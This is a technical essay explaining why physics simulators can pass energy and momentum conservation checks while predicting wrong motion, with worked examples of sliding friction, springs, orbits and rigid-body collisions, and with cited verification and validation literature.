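# Simulator exploits that satisfy every conservation law

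## What a physics simulator computes and what a conservation check tests

A physics simulator is a program that predicts how bodies move when forces act on them. It takes the positions and speeds of a robot, a car or a falling box at one moment, calculates where they will be a few milliseconds later, and repeats this step to produce a whole trajectory. Engineers use simulators to try out designs that would be slow, costly or dangerous to test on hardware. Roboticists also use them to train controllers, since a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking. No simulator reproduces nature exactly, so users need to find out how far they can trust it. A common and easy test is to check whether the simulated motion obeys the conservation laws of physics, under which energy, momentum and angular momentum should neither appear from nowhere nor vanish.

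A simulator can pass that test and still predict the wrong motion. For example, its floor may be less slippery than the real floor, or it may treat a flexible robot leg as perfectly rigid. Such errors do the most damage when a search procedure looks for the behavior that scores best in the simulator, because the search tends to settle on behavior whose scores the errors inflate.

### State, parameters and the time step

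The state of a simulated system is the set of numbers the program needs to predict what happens next. For a box sliding across a table, position and velocity are enough. For a robot arm, the state consists of the angle and turning speed of every joint. Parameters are numbers that normally stay fixed during a run, such as masses, lengths and surface friction.

An equation of motion ties state, parameters and forces together. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the standard form for a robot made of linked parts:

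M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ + Jᵀw

Here q lists the joint angles, q̇ their rates of change and q̈ their accelerations. M describes the masses and their distribution, C describes effects that depend on speed, such as centrifugal force, and g is the pull of gravity. On the right, τ is the motor torques, and the last term converts an outside push w, such as the floor pressing on a foot, into torques at the joints. The equation is Newton's "force equals mass times acceleration", rewritten for a chain of bodies.

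A simulator advances time in short, discrete intervals called time steps. At each step, it solves the equation for the accelerations and uses them to update the velocities and positions. Typical steps in robot benchmarks last 2 or 4 milliseconds. Each step introduces a small numerical error, and shorter steps usually reduce it but require more computing. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three current physics engines with laboratory measurements. It used 180 steps per second for rigid objects and cloth, but 900 for soft solid bodies to keep the calculation from diverging.

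Someone or something also has to decide what the motors do. A policy is a rule that chooses actions from observations, for instance motor torques from joint angles and camera images. An optimizer is any search procedure that picks the policy or design scoring best in the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the score of a policy π as an expected sum of rewards over time,

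J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (The formula is slightly simplified: their robot has to infer its state from sensor readings.) The optimizer works with the simulated value of J alone. The difference between that value and the one the same policy earns on the real system is the reality gap. Usage varies on this point. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference in scores the "performance gap" and keep "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments themselves. They also point out that a simulator need not be exact for a policy to transfer, provided the policy tolerates the differences.

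### Two kinds of law in one equation

When a block slides to a halt on a level table, the only force on it along the table is friction, f. By Newton's second law, the block's mass times its acceleration equals the total force on it, so ma = −f. This equation holds for wood, steel and ice, but it has two unknowns, a and f, so it can't determine the motion unless something else supplies f.

The usual choice is the Coulomb friction law, which limits the friction force f to a fixed multiple μ of the force pressing the surfaces together. The multiple μ, called the friction coefficient, is a property of the pair of surfaces. In the simplest version, the friction on a sliding block is exactly at the limit, so f = μmg and the block slows down at the rate μg. A block that starts at 2 m/s then travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, which is 0.68 m if μ is 0.3 and 1.02 m if μ is 0.2.

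Newton's law, conservation of momentum and conservation of energy are balance laws, which hold for every material. Constitutive laws describe particular materials or devices. They include the friction rule and the rules for how much objects rebound from a collision, how far a rubber block stretches under a load and how much torque a motor delivers at a given current. Nobody can derive the numbers in these laws from Newton's law, so Wang and colleagues measured theirs by tilting planes, colliding objects and stretching samples of foam.

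Both the form of a constitutive law and its numerical values can be uncertain. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real friction varies with sliding speed and real materials deform under pressure, while simulators use point contacts and simplified friction rules to save computing time. In the robot equation above, the balance laws fix the overall structure, and constitutive laws must supply τ and w.

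### What a conservation check records

A conservation check keeps accounts. At every time step it reads the position and velocity of each body and computes the total energy, momentum and angular momentum. It then compares the changes with what should have caused them. For energy, the account reads:

change in mechanical energy = work done by motors and other outside forces − energy lost to friction, damping and impacts

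The work a motor does over one step is its torque times the angle through which the joint turned. The heat from sliding friction is the friction force times the distance slid. An energy check must include both, because a walking robot's motors add energy with every stride and a sliding block loses all its kinetic energy to friction. A test that required constant mechanical energy would reject a correct simulation of either. Momentum must change by the external force times the elapsed time, and angular momentum by the external torque times the elapsed time.

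The block has a mass of 1 kg and starts with 2 joules of kinetic energy, and μ is 0.3. Friction of 2.94 newtons acts over 0.68 m and turns all 2 joules into heat. The same force acts for 0.68 seconds and removes all of the block's momentum, 2 kg·m/s. Any energy or momentum left unaccounted for is called the residual. It measures the simulator's numerical error, and the user decides how large a residual to accept.

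The cleanest test cases have no outside forces. *Dojo* (2022), a paper that introduced a physics engine of the same name, simulated a humanoid floating freely in space, moved its joints at random for one second and measured how far its total momentum drifted from zero. Internal motors cannot change a floating body's total momentum, so any drift is an error. Dojo held momentum constant to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, while MuJoCo, a widely used engine, drifted. Over a further 100 seconds, Dojo's energy showed small bounded oscillations that shrank with the time step, as a discretization error should.

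More complex scenes need looser tolerances. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that build simulated scenes, allows momentum to change by at most 5 percent in a collision and requires an elastic collision to keep at least 95 percent of its kinetic energy. For soft bodies and fluids, it checks only necessary conditions, such as energy falling steadily without jumping up. It also tests a block on an incline, whose acceleration must be within 5 percent of g(sin θ − μ cos θ). The formula takes μ from the scenario, so the test checks whether the engine used the value it was given, but not whether any real pair of surfaces has that coefficient of friction.

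### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

The standard engineering terms for this difference are verification and validation. Verification establishes internal consistency, meaning that the simulator correctly solves its own equations. Validation concerns fidelity, or how closely the predictions match the real system for a stated use. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, uses a formula he credits to Boehm and Blottner, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". An air-flow program that assumes air cannot be compressed may solve its equations flawlessly, but its answer will be useless for a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound. Roache attributes that failure to the modeling, not the code.

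The National Academies' *Procedures for Verification and Validation of Computer Simulations Used for Roadside Safety* (2011) classifies conservation checks as verification and reserves the word "validation" for comparisons with physical experiments. Conservation checks are only one part of verification. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines code verification as determining whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms, and a program could implement an algorithm incorrectly without changing the total energy.

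In a worked case from the National Academies' *Benchmark Cases*, a chapter of the roadside safety report, a simulation passes its energy check but fails part of a comparison with a real crash. A simulated two-tonne pickup truck hits a steel guardrail at 101.5 km/h and an angle of 25.5 degrees, matching a crash test from 1995. Total energy varied by 1.3 percent over the run, well within the 10 percent the rules allow, and the simulation passed every other solution check. The chapter notes that this does not make the simulation valid. The analysts then compared six recorded motions of the truck with the real crash, using a measure that scores errors in size and timing, with a limit of 40. Sideways acceleration, vertical acceleration and pitching rate failed, with scores between 43 and 48. These were narrow misses, and only the pitching rate failed a second statistical measure, so the model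 was not a bad one. But the energy balance did not show where the simulated truck's motion would differ from the real one's.

Researchers have disputed whether anyone can validate a simulator. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that one can demonstrate the truth of a proposition only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can upset the conclusion. The mathematical parts of a model may be closed in this sense, but the whole model is not, because it depends on parameters that nobody knows completely and on assumptions that may fail in the next application. Agreement with data can confirm a model to some degree but cannot prove it true, because two wrong assumptions can cancel each other and make a faulty model look correct.

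Roache dismisses this argument as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing" and accuses Oreskes and colleagues of lacking any concept of error tolerance or range of applicability. For engineering purposes he has the stronger argument. Someone building a guardrail needs only predictions good enough for a stated purpose, which is why fidelity has to be relative to a use. But the dispute does not affect the point about conservation checks. Oreskes and colleagues hold that a match between a numerical solution and an exact one does not show whether either corresponds to reality. Roache holds that programmers can and should complete code verification without any physical experiment, and a test that needs no experiment cannot reveal how slippery a real floor is. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, conclude that engineers can carry out verification with a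 high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

Wang and colleagues measured how closely current engines reproduce the motion of real objects. They recorded twenty trials per task with motion-capture cameras, then rebuilt the scenes in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton using the measured physical parameters and otherwise default settings. They divided each engine's error by the typical deviation of a single real trial from the average trial, so a score below 1 means the engine came closer to the average than a real trial typically does. For a metal cube sliding down a slope, the engines scored between 0.58 and 1.95. For a cube on a turntable, Isaac Sim scored 0.17 and Newton 20.04. For a bouncing rubber ball, even the best engine scored 15.6. All three engines implement Newtonian mechanics and used the same measured parameters, so the spread between them must come from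 contact models, solvers and settings.

### A can that gains energy from nothing

An energy check does catch some simulator errors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) audits simulated benchmarks that score robot policies by how often they complete a task. Its tool, SimuGuard, records the motor commands, the motion of every body and all contacts at each physics step, and can replay an episode exactly. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark counts the episode as a failure by the policy.

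The can weighs 10 grams in the simulation and gains 2.4 joules in one step, as much energy as it would gain by falling about 25 metres. It did not fall and no motor pushed it, so an energy check on that step would show a gain with no source. A momentum check might well pass, since a contact force that pushes the can one way and the basket the other leaves their total momentum unchanged. This is a good reason to check energy and momentum together.

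Zhou and colleagues traced the jump to PhysX, the benchmark's physics engine. Its collision routine discards triangles below a fixed size as degenerate, and the triangles in a thin basket wall can fall below that size. The engine then calculates that the can is about 2 cm inside a wall it does not touch, and removes the false overlap in one step by throwing the can out. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and the ejections disappeared. The error had also sometimes helped the policy. Of 19 successful episodes in the original runs that contained such a jump, 10 failed when the researchers replayed them with the ejection slowed down.

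SimuGuard, which is not a conservation check, compares an object's speed with what a fall or a push from the robot could explain. It ignores the work done on the object, so people have to review what it flags. On the can task, engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real. The can is still a clear example of what an energy check can detect, because the program produced motion whose energy its own physics cannot account for.

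If the collision routine works perfectly but the friction coefficient between the can and the robot's fingers is set too high, the simulated gripper will carry a can that would slip out of a real one. The simulation still creates no energy, and every force has an equal and opposite reaction, so a conservation check would miss this error.

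## Why a conservation check passes whatever the friction coefficient

A physics engine that accounts for energy and momentum perfectly will do so for any friction coefficient the user enters, including one that is too high, as in the gripper example. This is easy to overlook because the field values conservation highly. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of learned programs that predict how a scene will unfold, counts guarantees of energy and momentum conservation as part of the "unshakeable cornerstone" of safety-critical simulation. It also lists friction-cone constraints, which enforce the Coulomb limit on friction, but that guarantee likewise holds for whatever coefficient μ the user enters.

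The argument has three steps:

1. A conservation check takes every entry in its accounts from the simulator's own masses, forces and losses.
2. Any exact solution of the simulator's equations balances those accounts, whatever values the parameters have.
3. The check therefore gives the same result for a right value and a wrong one, so a pass is no evidence for either.

### Where the numbers in the check come from

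Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) compared five physics engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* and included tests of energy and momentum. Their software calculated both from the simulated motion and the model's masses. For a sliding block, the calculation also needs the friction force, which comes from the simulator's own contact routine, so none of the numbers are measured on a real floor.

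Floor friction plays no part in the cleanest test by Erez and colleagues, which uses a floating humanoid and which *Dojo* later adopted. For the energy measurement, they also switched off the motors, the joint limits and contacts between the limbs. An engine can therefore get a perfect score on this test without anyone choosing a friction coefficient.

### Why the accounts balance for every value

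The robot equation M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + Jᵀw shows why. Multiplying both sides by the joint speeds q̇ turns each force into a power, or energy per second. Let E be the kinetic energy, ½q̇ᵀMq̇, plus the potential energy due to gravity. The terms in M, C and g then add up to the rate at which E changes, which leaves

dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ + q̇ᵀJᵀw

This equation is the energy account. The first term on the right is the power of the motors, and the second is the power of the contact forces, which is negative when friction turns motion into heat. The derivation uses a fixed mathematical relation between C and M, but not the value of any mass, length or friction coefficient. If the user changes μ, the contact force w and the resulting motion change, but the two sides of the equation remain equal.

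A check can reject a negative μ, which would push a sliding block forward, by requiring that friction never adds energy. Every positive value meets that requirement. Lutter, Silberbauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentiable Newton Euler Algorithm for Multi-body Model Learning*, fitted models to two laboratory pendulum machines and wrote the drag in a joint as a torque −μᵥq̇. Its power is −μᵥq̇², which is positive only if μᵥ is negative. Collisions are less clear-cut, because the balance laws allow a range of outcomes and one classical impact law can imply an energy gain when friction acts (*On a paradox in the impact dynamics of smooth rigid bodies*, 2017).

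### A block braking from 4 m/s

For the block on a level table, the whole argument fits in two lines. The block stops after a distance v²/(2μg) and a time v/(μg), so

heat = friction force × distance = μmg × v²/(2μg) = mv²/2

momentum removed = friction force × time = μmg × v/(μg) = mv

In both lines μ cancels. Lower friction means a weaker force acting over a longer slide, and the product stays the same. For a block of 1 kg moving at 4 m/s, two different floors give:

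| | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Friction force | 7.85 N | 4.91 N |
| Stopping time | 0.51 s | 0.82 s |
| Stopping distance | 1.02 m | 1.63 m |
| Heat produced | 8 J | 8 J |
| Momentum removed | 4 kg·m/s | 4 kg·m/s |

If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real floor has one of 0.5, the simulated block stops well short of a wall 1.3 m away, while the real block hits it at 1.8 m/s. The energy account for the simulated run still balances exactly.

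A simulator can conserve energy even if the form of its friction law is wrong. Suppose it uses a drag proportional to speed, as in thick oil, and an engineer picks the drag coefficient so that a block starting at 4 m/s slides 1.63 m. The block's 8 joules of kinetic energy again become heat. At a starting speed of 2 m/s, this simulator predicts a slide of 0.82 m, while Coulomb friction with μ = 0.5 gives 0.41 m. Exactly 2 joules become heat in both cases.

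Real programs solve their equations only approximately, so the residual is not zero and may depend slightly on μ. Many engines update the speed first and then move the body at the new speed. For the block, this undercounts the distance slid in each step, and the heat falls short by a fraction μgh/v of the starting energy, where h is the time step. With steps of 2 milliseconds, the shortfall is 0.39 percent for μ = 0.8 and 0.25 percent for μ = 0.5. Both are well within the 10 percent allowed for total energy in roadside crash simulations. The smaller residual is not evidence that 0.5 is closer to the real floor's coefficient, because lowering μ always reduces the residual, and tuning μ to minimize it would drive μ to zero.

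Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real floor has a coefficient of either 0.8 or 0.5. The program performs the same calculation in both cases, so a pass is equally probable in both. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so an engineer who thought the two floors equally likely before the check should still think so afterwards. A single slide on the real floor would be far more informative. If the block stops after 1.60 m, and errors in such a test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, that result is more than 60 times as likely with a coefficient of 0.5 as with 0.8.

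### Without friction, a wrong energy also stays constant

One might suspect that the trick lies in the heat term, which can absorb whatever energy the block loses. But the argument works just as well for systems that lose nothing. Physicists describe such a system by its Hamiltonian H, a function that gives the total energy for any positions q and momenta p. Hamilton's equations derive the motion from that function:

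q̇ = ∂H/∂p,  ṗ = −∂H/∂q

Along the resulting motion, the energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)q̇ + (∂H/∂p)ṗ = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The terms cancel for every H that does not itself change with time, whether or not it describes the real system.

Take a 1 kg weight on a frictionless track, attached to a spring. Its energy is H = p²/(2m) + kx²/2. The real spring has a stiffness k of 64 newtons per metre, but the simulator uses 100. Someone pulls the weight 10 cm to one side and lets go. Energy stays constant in both systems, at 0.32 joules in the real one and 0.50 joules in the simulation. After 1.57 seconds, the real weight has completed two full oscillations and the simulated one two and a half, so they are at opposite ends of the track.

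Noether's theorem, which Emmy Noether published in 1918, gives the general reason. For systems of this kind, every continuous symmetry of the laws of motion has a corresponding quantity that stays constant. If the laws are the same at all times, that quantity is energy. If they are the same at all places, it is momentum, and if they are the same in all directions, it is angular momentum. The simulated spring is too stiff, but its stiffness doesn't change over time, so its energy stays constant. Passing the check is a sign that the simulated laws have the right symmetries, but many wrong laws have them too. A neural network that learns an energy function from data and then conserves it can also pass, even if the function it learned is wrong.

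Some engines build momentum conservation into their time steps. Dojo derives its update rule from a discrete version of the principle of least action, and the rule preserves momentum whatever masses the user supplies.

### Confidence in the code

Passing a conservation check is evidence that the code is correct, because programming mistakes often create or destroy energy. Suppose an engineer thinks the code has a 70 percent chance of being correct and the friction coefficient, independently, a 60 percent chance. The chance that both are right is then 42 percent. If a correct program always passes the check and a faulty one passes one time in five, a pass raises confidence in the code to 92 percent and confidence in both together to 55 percent. Further checks of the same kind can raise the second figure towards 60 percent but never above it, because they do not test the friction coefficient.

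Conservation checks can reveal real faults. Erez and colleagues report that PhysX and Havok, two engines built for games, ignored Coriolis forces at the time. These forces are part of the C term in the robot equation, and the energy derivation above does not hold without them. A spinning body of irregular shape would also not conserve its angular momentum, even with no outside force on it.

Numerical errors can also look like wrong physics. Erez and colleagues simulated a robot hand gripping an object while the arm swung about. The largest time step at which the hand kept its grip was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Every engine they tested held the object when the steps were short enough, so at longer steps the hand dropped something that the engine's own equations would have kept in place. A user who saw only the drop might blame the friction coefficient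 and raise it, adding a second error. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, a guide for users of air-flow simulations, warns that errors can cancel each other and lead to false conclusions in validation. It therefore places consistency checks, such as whether the flow through a duct conserves mass, at the start of code verification. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) also states that verification must precede validation.

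None of this helps determine which value of μ is right. Erez and colleagues distinguish numerical errors from model errors. They say that correcting model errors requires system identification, which means fitting parameters to measurements, and that this is generally harder than simulation.

### Known ranges for a parameter

Engineers usually know something about a surface. Suppose a handbook gives a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.8 for the two materials. A block moving at 4 m/s must stop within 1.02 to 1.63 m, so a simulator set to 0.1, which predicts a slide of more than 8 m, is wrong. The error shows up only by comparison with the handbook range, because a conservation check passes for any coefficient.

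The reasoning is sound, but it depends entirely on the handbook. The simulator set to 0.1 also passes the conservation check, so the check does not narrow the range. Theory alone shows that the coefficient cannot be negative. The other limits come from experiments in which people slid one material over another and measured the force.

In the National Academies' roadside safety procedures, calibration means setting a parameter from experiments or the literature. An analyst who takes a material property from a handbook can then validate the model with a laboratory test, because the test was not used to build it. Calibration and validation both use evidence from outside the simulator, so checking a parameter against known ranges counts as validation.

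Dojo's builders could not get the friction coefficient of a real box on a real table from the engine's excellent momentum score, so they estimated it from an existing set of recorded throws. They cut each recording into groups of three consecutive positions and had the engine predict the third from the first two. They then adjusted 25 numbers, the friction coefficient and three coordinates for each of the box's eight corners, to minimize the distance between the predicted and recorded positions. The results came within 5 percent of the box's true shape and of the friction coefficient that best fitted the data. This method works because the predicted positions depend on μ. For the braking block, a 10 percent increase in μ shortens the predicted slide by 9 percent but does not change the energy balance.

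### Systems with many conserved quantities

A more mathematical objection is that energy is only one conserved quantity, and some systems have enough of them to fix the entire path, though not the timing. The classic example is a planet orbiting a heavy star. Its energy and angular momentum stay constant, and so does the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis of the orbit and whose length sets how stretched the orbit is. Together, these three quantities determine the ellipse, so a simulator that conserves them all keeps the planet on the right path, but it can still get the timing wrong.

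A simulator that conserves energy, angular momentum and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector will get an orbit right, but only for the star in the model. Suppose the simulated star is 10 percent too light, and the planet starts at distance r with the sideways speed that keeps the real planet on a circle. Because the pull is weaker, the simulated planet follows an ellipse that reaches out to 1.25r, and each revolution takes 26 percent longer than the real one. All three quantities stay constant throughout, so the simulation passes the conservation check.

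The conserved quantities determine the path only once somebody has computed their values, and the formulas for them contain the model's parameters. The planet's energy per kilogram is v²/2 − GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. The formula for the vector also contains M. If M is wrong, the formulas give the wrong constants, and the simulated planet follows the ellipse those constants determine. Computing the constants with the true mass would expose the error, but astronomers have to get that mass from observations.

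This objection matters even less for robots than for planets. Erez and colleagues say that typical robotic systems do not conserve energy, momentum or any other known quantity, so they measured accuracy mostly by comparing each engine with its own results at a time step of 1/64 millisecond. That test covers motors and contacts, but the reference is again the simulator's own solution.

### Applying the check to measured motion

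The same energy check is much more informative when the motion comes from a camera instead of the simulator. Suppose the real block starts at 4 m/s and slides 1.63 m. A simulator with μ = 0.8 calculates a friction force of 7.85 newtons, which would produce 12.8 joules of heat over that distance. The block had only 8 joules to lose, so the check fails by 4.8 joules. If the model has no friction term, it can't account for the 8 joules lost, and the analyst knows that it omits some source of loss. The check also exposes an incorrect spring stiffness. Calculated with the simulator's stiffness of 100, the energy of the real weight varies between 0.32 and 0.50 joules as it moves back and forth, instead of staying constant.

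So an energy balance can detect a wrong parameter value or a missing loss, and it does so here because the speed and distance were measured on the real system. Comparing a model with such measurements is validation, though the arithmetic is the same as in the check that passed for every μ. Solving the energy balance for μ, which is system identification, gives μ = v²/(2gd), where v is the measured speed and d is the measured distance.

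When measured motion fails a balance, however, the failure alone doesn't identify the cause. If the floor slopes downhill by two degrees but the analyst assumes it is level, a surface with a coefficient of 0.5 will appear to have one of about 0.46. Lutter and colleagues found a far larger distortion with one of their machines, a cart on a track carrying a pendulum. They recorded it while a controller repeatedly swung the pendulum up and then let it fall unpowered. Some of the models they fitted to these recordings had no friction term and could represent only motion that conserves energy. The fit gave the pendulum a mass of 3,000 grams instead of about 120, and the cart a mass of 2 kilograms instead of half a kilogram. A simulation with these masses conserves energy by construction, so it would pass any energy check even though its pendulum is 25 times too heavy. The best predictions in the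 study came from models that included a friction term.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the general problem using Kennedy and O'Hagan's statistical framework, which separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from the error that remains with the best possible parameters. If an analyst ignores that remaining error, the fitted parameters may absorb it and look more precise than they are. A good fit to one set of recordings is therefore weak evidence that the fitted values are right, so the National Academies' procedures allow an experiment to calibrate a model or to validate it, but not both.

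Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), which has applied to European car safety ratings since January 2026, puts these distinctions into practice. Each simulation must first meet numerical limits. For example, the energy in spurious zigzag distortions of the computer model must stay below 10 percent of the peak internal energy, and any mass added to speed up the calculation must stay below 5 percent of the total. The manufacturer must submit its results at least two weeks before the matching physical tests, in which a sled carrying a crash dummy reproduces the impact. Euro NCAP then compares the simulated and measured signals. If they differ too much, it may let the manufacturer repeat the simulation, but only with changes to the dummy's starting position, the seat's initial shape, the belt's position and the recorded crash pulse. The manufacturer can't change the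 material or contact settings, including the friction coefficients, to make the simulation match.

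## What conservation laws leave undecided when rigid bodies collide

In the sliding-block example, the conservation check missed an error in a single number. Conservation laws leave more undecided in collisions. When several contacts close at once, or when a single contact involves friction, the laws allow a range of motions after the impact, and the simulator's developer has to supply a rule that picks one. The simulator can then apply that rule without numerical error and satisfy every conservation law exactly, while the real objects move in a different way that also satisfies those laws.

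Much of this freedom comes from treating bodies as perfectly rigid. Real bodies dent, vibrate and spring back during a collision, and these changes determine how they separate. A perfectly rigid body can't dent, so its velocity changes instantly when it collides. Treating bodies as rigid saves a lot of computation, but it leaves out the process that would have determined the outcome.

### Three balls in a row

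Two equal balls, B and C, rest against each other on a frictionless track, and a third equal ball, A, hits B at 1 m/s. No energy turns into heat. If a, b and c are the velocities afterwards, conservation of momentum and energy require

a + b + c = 1,  a² + b² + c² = 1

These two equations have three unknowns, and their solutions form a circle. Since the balls can't pass through one another, a can't exceed b and b can't exceed c, which leaves one sixth of the circle. One end of this arc is (0, 0, 1), where A and B stop and C leaves at full speed, as in the desk toy called Newton's cradle. The other end is (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), where A bounces back and B and C move off together. Every point in between also conserves momentum and energy.

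Vouga, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, note that the two laws completely determine the motion of two colliding balls but not of three or more. What is missing, they say, is information about the materials and about how shocks travel through them. A simple calculation shows how the materials decide. Put a small linear spring at each contact, to stand for the slight give of the balls. The result then depends on which contact is stiffer:

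| Stiffness of the contacts | Ball A (m/s) | Ball B (m/s) | Ball C (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B much stiffer than B–C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equal | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| B–C much stiffer than A–B | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Making both springs a thousand times stiffer shortens the collision but leaves these velocities unchanged, because only the ratio of the two stiffnesses matters. In a rigid model both stiffnesses are infinite, so their ratio is undefined and the model cannot determine the velocities.

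The textbook outcome is only an approximation for real cradles. In *Rocking Newton's cradle* (2004), Hutzler, Delaney and colleagues found in simulation and experiment that the first impact breaks up the line and sets every ball moving, because the balls are elastic rather than rigid. They also describe an earlier five-ball simulation in which the first three balls rebounded slightly and the fourth carried off about 12 percent of the momentum. In an experiment in *A Single Collision between Three Objects Cannot Be Described Using Only Two Conservation Equations* (2022), a heavy mallet took the place of the first ball. The conservation laws again allowed many outcomes, and the relative mass and stiffness of the mallet and the balls explained the one that occurred.

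### How simulators choose

Many simulators use a complementarity rule, which ties the impulse at each contact (force multiplied by the time it acts) to the speed at which the surfaces separate. In the elastic version, surfaces must separate at least as fast as they approached, and exactly that fast wherever an impulse acts. A approaches B at 1 m/s, so b − a = 1. B and C were not approaching each other, so c − b = 0. Combined with conservation of momentum, these equations give final velocities (a, b, c) of (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). *Reflections on Simultaneous Impact* (Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) points out that this rule conserves momentum and energy but makes B and C move off together, where a real cradle would send C off on its own.

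The main alternative is to resolve one pair of balls at a time. A hits B and stops, then B hits C and stops, which gives (0, 0, 1). This gives the right result for the cradle but can give wrong results for other collisions. When a box lands flat on one face, its four lower corners hit the floor at the same moment, and the box should bounce straight up. If the program resolves the corners one after another, the box can fly off at an angle, even though it has gained no energy.

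Smith and colleagues list five requirements for a correct method: it must conserve momentum, keep energy within bounds, preserve symmetry, let touching bodies separate, and never pull bodies together. Each of the three existing families of methods they examined failed one requirement, and they built a new method that meets all five. For the row of three balls, it gives velocities of (0, 0, 1). But the outcome with equal springs, (−0.13, 0.15, 0.98), also meets all five, so even these requirements don't determine how real balls move.

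A conservation check catches some bad choices. Seghete and Murphey (2017), in *A propagative model of simultaneous impact*, simulated the three balls in the Bullet engine. For perfectly elastic collisions, the energy after impact was up to 30 percent too high, and raising the simulation rate from 60 to 6,000 steps per second did not change the error. At some impact speeds Bullet did conserve energy, but its prediction of where the balls go was still far from the experimental results, so a conservation check at those speeds alone would not have revealed the problem.

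Exactly simultaneous impacts are rare in nature but common in simulators. A program that advances in steps of a few milliseconds treats all the collisions within a step as one event. A walking robot also usually has one foot on the ground when the other lands. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes such time-stepping methods as the basis of most widely used simulators, but notes that they lose accuracy by blurring contact events over a step. Handling each event separately would not remove the ambiguity, because the outcome of several impacts can depend on the order the program processes them in.

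### The energy ellipse for a single contact

Friction makes the outcome uncertain even when only one point touches. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the range of possible outcomes is when a flat object moving in a vertical plane hits a fixed floor. It uses a construction from *A new algebraic rigid body collision law based on impulse space considerations* (Chatterjee and Ruina, 1998).

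The object has three velocities: sideways, vertical and spin. At the contact point, the floor delivers an impulse P with one component along the floor, Pₜ, and one perpendicular to it, Pₙ. The momentum laws connect the velocities before the impact, v, with those after it, v′:

v′ = v + M⁻¹JᵀP

With M and Jᵀ as in the robot equation, this gives three equations for five unknowns: the three new velocities and the two components of the impulse P. Fazeli and colleagues count six unknowns, which would be right if the floor could also twist the object. Choosing P determines the new velocities, so the remaining question is which impulses are allowed.

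Energy sets a limit. Let u be the velocity of the contact point just before impact, and let D = JM⁻¹Jᵀ, which tells how much that velocity changes per unit of impulse. The kinetic energy then changes by

ΔE = u·P + ½PᵀDP

A passive floor cannot add energy, so ΔE must be zero or negative. Because the second term is positive for every impulse except zero, the impulses that meet this condition fill an ellipse in the plane of Pₜ and Pₙ. The impulse at the centre of the ellipse would bring the contact point completely to rest.

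The object also can't sink into the floor, so the contact point must not still be moving downwards when the impact ends. This rules out every point on one side of a straight line through the centre of the ellipse. Half the ellipse remains (slightly less for some shapes, because the floor can push but not pull), and the conservation laws allow every point in it.

For example, a uniform 1 kg disc reaches the floor without spinning, moving 1 m/s to the right and 2 m/s downwards, with 2.5 joules of kinetic energy. Within the lawful half-ellipse, it can rebound at any speed from zero to 2.08 m/s. Its sideways velocity afterwards can be anything from 0.54 m/s to the left to 1.87 m/s to the right, though not in every combination with the rebound speed. Every outcome balances momentum and angular momentum exactly, and any lost kinetic energy counts as heat.

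### Friction and restitution rules

To predict a single outcome, a simulator adds two rules, each with its own coefficient. The coefficient of restitution, e, sets how much a collision rebounds, from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a full bounce. The friction coefficient, μ, limits the impulse along the floor to μ times the impulse perpendicular to it.

With e = 0.5, the disc rebounds at 1 m/s, half its incoming speed, which requires a perpendicular impulse of 3 N·s. If μ is 0.05, friction delivers 0.15 N·s and the disc leaves with a sideways speed of 0.85 m/s. Stopping the contact point from sliding takes 0.33 N·s, and under this rule friction delivers no more than that. The sideways speed is therefore 0.67 m/s for every μ above 0.11. Someone who measured that speed could tell that μ was at least 0.11, but not whether it was 0.2 or 0.8.

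Some lawful outcomes cannot be reached with any values of μ and e. For the disc, all the settings together cover 17 percent of the half-ellipse. This is an unfavourable case, because the predictions shrink to a narrow band when the contact point is straight below the centre of mass. In half of the lawful region, the contact point ends up sliding in the opposite direction, which Fazeli and colleagues call backspin. The friction rule can stop the sliding but not reverse it, so no setting produces backspin.

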